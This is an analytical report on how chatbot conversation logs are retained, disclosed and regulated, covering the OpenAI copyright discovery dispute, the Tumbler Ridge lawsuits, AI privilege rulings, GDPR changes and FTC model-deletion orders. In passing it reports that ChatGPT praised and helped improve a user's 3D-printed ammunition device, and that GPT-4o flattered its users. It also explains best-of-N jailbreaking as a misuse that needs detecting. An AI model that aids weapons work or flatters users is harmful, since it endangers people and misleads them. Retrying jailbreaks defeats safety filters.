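The publishers also wanted to see ChatGPT's responses from before the lawsuit. OpenAI compresses older chats for storage and has to decompress them before anyone can search their text, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and in August 2025 accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, dated December 2022 to November 2024.

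According to a brief OpenAI (2025) filed that December, the publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had some specific connection to the publishers' work. Multiplying those rates by the size of each sample gives an estimate of how many useful conversations it would contain.

| Sample | Useful conversations at 0.001% | Useful conversations at 0.006% |
|---|---|---|
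| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 84,000 |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 20 million | 200 | 1,200 |

Even 200 examples would let the publishers estimate the true rate to within about 14% (1.96 divided by the square root of 200), so they lost less by accepting the smaller sample than it might seem. This estimate is reliable only if the sample is random. If the missing chats differ from the rest, a larger sample taken the same way has the same fault.

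In October 2025 the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations, and OpenAI refused. It offered to search the sample for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles and hand over the matches. For the rest, it would supply statistics from classifiers that sort chats by topic. The publishers accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement, which OpenAI denied making. On 7 November, Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

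The two sides first disagreed about relevance. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had no particular connection to the case. The News Plaintiffs (2025) said they had never conceded this, and cited OpenAI's own research suggesting that 14% to 24% of users look for the sort of information newspapers publish. If those users would otherwise have read a newspaper, the chats could show that ChatGPT takes readers from newspapers. That would weaken OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. Wang found all 20 million chats relevant, some to the publishers' claims and the others to OpenAI's defence, which relies on how many people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news.

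OpenAI's argument was stronger on proportion. It had offered a less intrusive method, both sides had already used similar searches on the training data, and it said no one had explained why the method would fail. The publishers objected that search terms could reveal their lawyers' thinking. Stein later noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome option.

The privacy dispute was mainly about how much protection de-identification gives. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order limited how the lawyers could use the material. OpenAI replied that its software removes names and contact details but is not designed to remove private facts. In Dana's chat, it might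 delete the name and the clinic but leave the lesion, the sleeplessness and the worry about the manager. OpenAI also pointed out that the *New York Times*'s own reporters had identified a woman from supposedly anonymous AOL searches in 2006. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users.

Both sides also argued from precedent. Wang cited a case in which music publishers received five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI said that case was different because Anthropic had volunteered the records, but in May OpenAI's lawyer had called it the "most pertinent and relevant". In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that courts don't let people who sue Google search the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. OpenAI relied most on a 2010 decision in which an appeals court stopped a judge from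 handing over thousands of wiretapped phone calls without first separating the relevant ones.

In January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders, writing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He thought the wiretap case was different because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. Five months later the Supreme Court refused in *Chatrie* to treat phone users as having voluntarily given up their location records. *Chatrie* concerns police searches and does not control what private parties must exchange in a lawsuit, but lawyers resisting similar demands will surely cite it.

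### The logs OpenAI had already collected

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI produced a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers said about a tenth of the conversations were substitutes for ones they had picked. Some of the originals were missing because OpenAI had deleted them while the order to preserve chats was in force, and others because of a processing error.

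Then the publishers learned that OpenAI already had a large collection of chats with the identifying details removed. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "recently discovered". According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from regurgitating protected books and articles. They could therefore show how often ChatGPT repeated articles without the filter. OpenAI had objected that these conversations were unrepresentative and came from the same body of chats as the 20 million.

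In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. By their account, OpenAI had gathered 78 million chats and stripped out personal details by June 2023 for an internal project on regurgitation called Giraffe. Yet in May 2025 an OpenAI engineer swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be slow and expensive. The publishers say the same engineer admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could run such searches. They want the court to treat as proven that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" use of their work, to tell the jury so, and to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats.

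These are one side's allegations, and much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion. The engineer's two statements may be less contradictory than the publishers suggest, because searching 78 million prepared chats is far easier than searching tens of billions of compressed ones. But if OpenAI had already removed personal details from 78 million chats, it is harder to explain why it described doing so for 20 million as a larger job than any its engineer had done with the same tool.

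OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It described the disputed conduct as routine in a large lawsuit. It also said that the publishers had been able to inspect the collection of 78 million since April 2025, which they find hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long fight against producing it. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, goes up to 30 October 2026 and mentions no ruling on the request, but it reports that the court dismissed some of the *Times*' claims in August.

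OpenAI argued that users' privacy should keep the logs from the publishers, but it had used tens of millions of the same users' chats to study the question the publishers were asking. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, questioned OpenAI's concern for privacy in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data".

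OpenAI replies that using data internally is different from giving it to an opponent in a lawsuit. Similarly, an email company that scans messages for spam can reasonably refuse to give a litigant everyone's inbox. OpenAI says that it always removes identifying details before analysing the content of chats, and that no researcher was allowed to read the messages in its study of a million ChatGPT messages. In November 2025 it also said it was developing encryption that would stop even its own staff from reading most chats.

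This answers the complaint about hypocrisy fairly well, but it doesn't address OpenAI's advantage. Only OpenAI knew which collections existed and what its software could search, so the court had to rely on the company's word when deciding what to order. A neutral expert with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked the company's claims and found the relevant chats without giving anyone 20 million conversations.

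The *Times* has also used confidentiality to protect its own records. OpenAI asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, a tool the newspaper's staff use to access OpenAI's models, because the logs might undermine the claim that such models harm journalism. The *Times* cited the privilege that protects reporters' sources, and Wang refused to order disclosure. OpenAI complained that a party to the case had received more protection than millions of people who had no part in it.

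### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI has also tried to keep chats out of public view when they could show that it was at fault. In June 2025 it banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who then opened a second one. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that chats on the first account had described gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had discussed them, some of whom wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm, and it did not tell anyone about them.

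On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Altman apologized in a letter to the town that spring. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI and Altman in California. The Canadian Press reports that they allege negligence.

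*Mother Jones* magazine published parts of the conversations that autumn. It reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and had later given advice on improving it. If this is accurate, the lawsuits are about what the chatbot said as well as the call OpenAI didn't make.

OpenAI asked the court to keep all the logs secret, citing the Stored Communications Act, British Columbia's privacy law and the Canadian police investigation. On 3 December District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request. The province itself opposed secrecy, the police had not asked for it, and in more than a month no person or institution in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. It had not relied on the Act in its December 2025 brief against producing the 20 million chats, where it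 would have been an obvious argument.

Corley ordered the release of the documents on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had asked to keep private. She refused their request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case.

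Privacy was a weaker argument here than in New York because the user was dead, much of the material was already public, and the chats were evidence about the conduct of the company that wanted them sealed. A future case may be harder, for example if a living user objects to disclosing chats that would help a plaintiff.

### When a company should call the police

Under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, software flags conversations about harming other people and staff review them. Staff may contact the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. After the shooting, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives. The company then told him in a letter that it had relaxed its criteria for reporting users to the police, so staff could report a user who had not named a target, a method and a time. It said it would have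 reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

TechSpot reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a user in Florida who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Local police found that he had also sent her anonymous messages. They arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. OpenAI does not publish how often it makes such reports.

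Lowering the threshold for reporting users to police would produce more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers find 10,000 users a year whose chats about violence are alarming enough for a ban, and that ten of them would go on to attack someone. Reporting everyone would alert police to all ten, but also to 9,990 people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. Some of them might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have calmed them down. Requiring a named target and date would produce far fewer false alarms, but it would miss people like Van Rootselaar.

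The law gives companies limited guidance. The closest American precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A chatbot company could reply that it has no patients and cannot assess a stranger from a few messages. But staff read Van Rootselaar's chats and judged them dangerous enough for a ban, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it knew nothing. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

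### Whether a chat can be privileged

Some conversations stay out of court even when they are relevant. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential exchanges in which a client seeks legal advice from a lawyer, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two American judges ruled on whether these protections cover conversations with AI and reached different results.

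In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff, who sits in the same Manhattan court as Stein, ruled against Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of fraud. After learning that he was under investigation, Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative to work on his defence, and agents had seized the results. Rakoff found no attorney–client privilege, because Claude is not a lawyer and because the exchanges were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company collected users' prompts and might disclose them to the authorities. He also found that the material was not work product, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for it, and suggested that the answer might have been different if they had.

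In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected the ChatGPT records of a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer, treating them as her work product. A person loses that protection by showing the material to an opponent, or by sharing it in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands. Patti reasoned that AI programs are tools, not people, so she had not lost the protection by using ChatGPT.

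The outcomes differed partly because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, and the federal rules for civil cases protect material that a party prepares personally. But the judges also disagreed about what it means to type something into a chatbot. One objection to Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy is that lawyers and clients use commercial email every day without losing privilege, even though email companies also store messages and answer warrants. Neither ruling binds other courts, but if other judges follow Rakoff, a company's decision to keep and reuse chats would weaken its users' legal protection.

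In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, Altman suggested the need for "something like 'AI privilege'" and wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". There is a serious argument for this. In 1996 the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy because patients who feared disclosure might not speak freely enough for treatment to work. Many people now tell chatbots things they would once have told a therapist or no one. Morgan pointed out that a 15-year-old may type something he would not tell a parent or a friend, without realising that an expert hired by the other side could quote it.

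The Supreme Court's reason for protecting therapy conversations is also an argument against a privilege for chatbot conversations. The Court expected people to stay silent without protection, but more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week without any privilege. Publicity about court cases might discourage them, though so far the number of users has kept growing. A privilege would also keep evidence from courts, including some that would help the weaker side. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, based their lawsuit against OpenAI on the ChatGPT conversations they found on his phone.

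Lawyers and doctors accept duties in return for confidentiality. They can lose their licences for misusing what they hear, and they may not profit from a client's or patient's secrets. OpenAI, by contrast, may use consumers' chats for training and some advertising. A privilege that stopped courts from obtaining chats but still allowed these uses would mainly protect the company.

Much would therefore depend on who held the privilege, which Altman did not address in his post. A client can give up attorney–client privilege, and the lawyer cannot insist on it against the client's wishes. An AI privilege that worked the same way would let Dana keep the chats about the manager from the employer, and let the Raines use their son's chats against OpenAI. If the company could invoke the privilege on its own, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for sealing the logs from Tumbler Ridge.

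## What privacy and consumer law already covers

Data protection law restrains the company that holds the conversations, whereas an AI privilege would restrain courts and opposing lawyers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Britain copied the regulation into its own law when it left the EU, so Dana has much the same rights. The law therefore does govern the records, but "ungoverned" could still be a fair description if regulators rarely enforce the rules, or if the rules miss what makes the records valuable.

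### What the rules require of a company that keeps chats

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must tell people why it collects their data and may not use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. Dana uploaded the hospital letter to find out what "lesion" means. Training a future model and choosing an advert are different uses. OpenAI can deal with this by listing such uses in its privacy policy beforehand, although European regulators warned in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

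Data minimisation means that a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. A related rule forbids it to keep data longer than necessary. Meta discarded near-duplicates and unsafe material before training on its users' chats, so a regulator could reasonably ask why a developer needs to keep every chat.

A company also needs a legal basis, one of six reasons that the GDPR accepts for using personal data. The most relevant for chatbots are the user's consent, a contract with the user, and the company's "legitimate interests". To rely on legitimate interests, a company must name the interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that the user's own interests don't outweigh it. OpenAI could name improving its answers as its interest. Dana could reply that chats from people who had agreed to training would work just as well, and that nobody expects a contractor to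 read their hospital letter. Neither argument clearly settles the question, which is why lawyers have disputed this basis for years.

The GDPR protects data about health, religion, politics and sex life more strictly than other data, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the stricter rule. Most long chat histories probably contain at least one sensitive item.

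California's Consumer Privacy Act starts from the opposite assumption, that a company may use data unless the law or the consumer stops it.

| Question | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company need a legal basis in advance? | Yes | No, but users can opt out of some uses, such as the sale of their data |
| Are later uses limited? | They must be compatible with the original purpose | They must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a disclosed or compatible purpose |
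| What about health and other sensitive data? | Usually needs explicit consent | Users can restrict some uses |
| Can users get a copy and have data deleted? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, but the company may keep data for internal uses that customers would reasonably expect |
| Who enforces the rules? | National regulators, and individuals in court | A state agency and the attorney general; individuals can sue only over certain data breaches |

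California's law is clearer than the GDPR about inferred data. It counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to build a profile of someone, so it would probably cover a note such as "worried about job". But people can restrict the use of their sensitive data only if the company processes it to infer characteristics about them. OpenAI tells users that it doesn't do this, and that statement also exempts it from the restriction.

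### Europe's rewrite of the rules on AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that delays AI Act deadlines took effect in July 2026, but the part on personal data is still a proposal. It would add an article to the GDPR allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI.

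Member states' governments changed their minds about this article within six months. In April they opposed it, and one report was headlined *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A compromise text of 21 May left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 21 October the governments agreed a joint position, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored it as Article 88 bis.

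The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies' commercial interests would automatically outweigh users' rights, even for decades-old chats or for people who were never customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, argues instead that companies must still weigh their interests against the user's, because that test is part of the legal basis the article refers to. Cornelißen is probably right about the wording. But if the test worked exactly as before, the article would add little, so judges might take it as a sign that AI companies should normally win.

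The governments also appear to have weakened the user's right to object. The Commission's draft included an "unconditional" right, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The October text refers instead to the GDPR's existing right to object. A company can override that right if it has compelling grounds, except in direct marketing. noyb points out that the existing right would apply even if the new article did not mention it.

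Sensitive data could remain in training material only if its presence was incidental. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties. Chatbot developers may struggle to argue that health data is incidental, since they know people ask chatbots about their illnesses.

EU governments rejected a proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which European data protection authorities had also opposed, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They added a rule that data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who could not identify the people in it. Contractors who label chats on OpenAI's behalf would still be covered by the GDPR, but an independent buyer of chat logs coded this way might not be, even if it could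 infer each writer's religion and income from the text.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, with negotiations to follow. It also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text, while noyb lists Germany among its supporters. Both could be partly right, because Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. The EU changes would affect Dana's rights only if Britain copied them.

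### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to act against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. The service returned about a month later, once OpenAI had added a form that let Europeans object to training on their data.

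The Garante completed its full investigation in November 2024, then fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had not shown it had a legal basis for training before it began, had explained its practices poorly, had no way to check users' ages, and had not reported the March 2023 breach. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI called the penalty "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

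OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the court decided the case on one of them. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised it on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then, and said it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. On 18 March 2026 the judge in Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) disagreed, holding that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

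The Court of Rome annulled the Data Protection Authority's whole order without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). More than three years after the ban, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for the training.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That seems to leave out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. Within days of the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg also annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, while confirming that Amazon had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

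Having a single regulator spares companies 27 conflicting decisions, but it also lets them influence which regulator they get by choosing where to set up. Choosing Ireland does not guarantee lenient treatment, since its regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. The Garante's record suggests that speed matters more than the size of the fine. Its temporary ban led to a change within weeks, while a court annulled its fine after about 16 months without OpenAI having to pay it.

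### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. Since 2019 it has sometimes ordered them to delete algorithms built with data they obtained, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The first such order was against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

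The clearest example of a company having to delete models built on its users' data is Everalbum, which ran a free photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum used customers' photos to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, and kept photos from people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement gave the company 90 days to destroy any model "developed in whole or in part" with the data. Everalbum confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the American law firm Mintz (2024). Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the FTC requires this because a model is a product of its data, so a company that deleted only the photos would keep most of what it had gained from them.

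The FTC then reached similar settlements over a children's weight-loss app called Kurbo, the education platform Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In the Kurbo case, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) also paid $1.5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC demanded the deletion of models even though their use was not the real issue.

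Ordering a company to delete models trained on improperly used data comes closer than any other remedy in existing law to taking away what a developer gained from its logs. But the FTC would find it hard to use against OpenAI, which has much more to lose than the companies in earlier cases. Suppose OpenAI were caught training on chats from a million ChatGPT users who had switched training off. Read literally, the wording of the FTC's Everalbum order would cover the whole model, and perhaps later models that learned from its outputs. Deleting them would disrupt more than a billion users, so the FTC would probably accept a fine and a promise to retrain.

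The FTC also needs a violation before it can act. Everalbum's customers thought they were storing photos, but OpenAI's policies disclose that it may train on chats. In 2024 the FTC warned companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic made its 2025 change openly, requiring every existing user to respond to a pop-up. The FTC has since loosened at least one protection for sensitive data. According to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, it dropped a policy requiring health apps to tell users about breaches of their medical data.

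### The states' subpoena

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer laws without waiting for the FTC. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena sought records about advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, the protection of minors and older people, OpenAI's models, and its internal policies, according to HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026). HNGN reports that the coalition includes dozens of states, while an Associated Press report carried in The Yeshiva World, *OpenAI Subpoenaed by Multiple States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (2026), says only "several". OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and pointed to its age prediction and parental controls.

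Privacy regulators usually ask what a company collects and whether it had permission. The states' subpoena to OpenAI also asks what the company does to keep people talking, which is closer to the source of its influence over users. Records on engagement and models could show, for example, how much weight OpenAI gave to thumbs-up data before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A subpoena is only a demand for documents, and the states have not announced any finding against OpenAI.

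### How much individual rights constrain a large company

OpenAI reports an average response time of under 72 hours for individual data requests, while the GDPR generally allows a month. In 2024 it denied only 534 of about 1.6 million requests for a copy of someone's data and 12,728 (1.7%) of about 750,000 deletion requests. It also received 76,626 requests to correct data.

Deletion gives Dana useful protection. Once OpenAI has deleted the chat about the biopsy and any memory saved from it, it can no longer use them to choose an advert, and an employer's lawyers can't obtain them. Deletion makes almost no difference to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI received only about one deletion request for every 400 people who used ChatGPT each week at the end of 2024. If those requests removed 1/400 of the training data, the invented learning curve used earlier, in which errors are proportional to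 n^−0.1, implies that a chatbot making 10 errors in every 100 answers would instead make about 10.0025.

| Share of logs deleted | Errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00 |
| 0.25% (one user in 400) | 10.00 |
| 10% | 10.11 |
| 50% | 10.72 |
| 90% | 12.59 |

Even if half of all users deleted everything, chatbot models trained afterwards would make only about 7% more errors, and existing models would be unaffected. The counts probably exclude people who delete single chats within ChatGPT, but including them would make little difference.

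Individual rights can have a larger effect when people coordinate. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki 2026), an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Chatbot users could similarly pool their records to test whether a company's replies favour its advertisers. According to the study, the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The governments' October position would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider unfounded or excessive.

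### Advantages that belong to no single user

Individual rights achieve little against a developer partly because people's data reveal things about other people. As the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues explain in *Too Much Data* (2022), if a platform can already predict a person's traits from similar users, that person loses little privacy by sharing and so accepts little in return. That person's data then make others easier to predict. Everyone can make a sensible choice and still end up with less privacy than they would have chosen together.

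Suppose a million volunteers let a company use their chats to train a classifier that detects fear of losing a job. The company could then run it on the next message from another user, Dana, even if Dana had deleted every earlier one. The GDPR would apply at that point because the classifier would be processing Dana's words, but it would not give Dana any say over whether the company built the classifier.

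Privacy law constrains a model less once it has been trained. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that authorities could order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. But the Board also considered companies that make such a model anonymous, so that nobody can realistically extract personal data from it. If using the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even though the training was unlawful. A company could therefore break the law to build a model and later run it lawfully, though it could still be fined for the training.

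Privacy law gives people even less control over lessons drawn from many conversations. If a developer learned from its logs that people who can't sleep respond better to reassurance than to statistics, that finding would not be anyone's personal data, so Dana would have no right to get a copy of it or have it deleted.

Consumer law restricts some uses of what a company learns from conversation logs. British and EU rules forbid sellers to disguise paid promotion as neutral advice, so a shop could not lawfully use a chatbot that hides its promotion, as the bookselling chatbot did in the experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. But labels and a warning did little to make the chatbot in that experiment less persuasive. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or poverty, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant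 harm. Manipulating someone into buying an unnecessary £40 insurance policy might not meet that threshold.

### Proposals to close the gap

Some legal scholars want companies to owe their users a duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin of Yale proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's secrets should have obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), arguing that a company should not use data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust it with their information. The duty would apply to conduct, so a company could breach it with a model that contained no personal data. Using Dana's biopsy to sell insurance would clearly be a breach, but it is harder to decide whether training a chatbot to prolong conversations would be.

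In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to making companies that hold personal data owe loyalty to their users. Directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users spend more time and money. Khan later chaired the FTC when it ordered the deletion of models in the Kurbo, Edmodo and Rite Aid cases. A statute could require companies to put users first, as the law does for patients at for-profit hospitals. Judges would still have to decide what is good for users who disagree with them. For example, many people liked GPT-4o, which flattered its users, and a court that called it disloyal would overrule their preference.

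A narrower law could forbid companies to use stored conversations to persuade people. A regulator could check compliance by asking a chatbot the same question with memory on and off and comparing its recommendations. But personal details added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the law would leave nearly all of it in place. A ban on training models with sales results might achieve more, but that training would be hard to distinguish from training a chatbot to explain things clearly. American courts might also reject such laws. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors, because it restricted speech.

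The third proposal is to require opt-in consent before companies train on chats, as the Stanford researchers recommend. It is easy to enforce, and developers already run their business services this way. The main objection is that too few people would agree. If 5% agreed, the invented curve implies about 35% more errors than if everyone's chats were available. The real loss might be smaller, because Meta needed only a small selection of its users' conversations, and a company could offer people something in return, as WildChat did with free access. A more serious problem is that volunteers may not resemble other users. A chatbot that learned mainly from enthusiasts could get worse at helping the people most careful about what they share.

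## Limiting who can read conversations while still detecting misuse

Even if a law required consent for training, developers would still store conversations to look for misuse. A developer could protect Dana from curious contractors, thieves and opposing lawyers by making itself unable to read her conversations, but that would make it harder to catch people who use its models to do harm.

### What investigators find in the logs

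On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Russian operatives had set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

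NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russians' chats revealed a lot about their campaign because they mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. Operatives boasted that news outlets had repeated their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. OpenAI checked the claims and concluded that stories placed in established media had probably reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the campaign from its output, since much of what the centre published was genuine research by its unsuspecting staff.

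Misuse investigations usually start with classifiers that score each exchange for signs of abuse. Staff then read the worst cases and look for other accounts that used the same payment card, internet address or pasted paragraph. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

OpenAI chose which case to publish. Stored chats clearly helped it work out what the campaigns had achieved, but the case is weaker evidence that it needed them to detect the misuse. A report to a superior about a fake think tank looks suspicious by itself, so a classifier might have caught it without any chat history.

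Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives an example of misuse that no single message reveals. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If a filter stops 99.5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 400 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%. A reviewer might ignore one blocked request but would easily notice 400 in a row.

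### Checking text as it passes through

Under zero data retention, classifiers check a prompt and its reply in real time, and the developer then discards the text. The developer's computers still have to read the prompt to answer it, so the customer relies on the developer's promise not to keep a copy.

The promise has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice. Its staff may then read the flagged content if OpenAI thinks this is necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm.

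The main loss is context, because the classifiers judge each exchange alone and investigators can't reread the text once it is gone, even if a later message makes it look worse. If OpenAI wrongly accuses a customer, the customer can't check the text either, unless it kept its own records.

### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models. It keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days on every "Covered Model", its label for models that could do much more damage if misused than earlier ones. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic adopted this policy voluntarily. The policy didn't affect consumers like Dana, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

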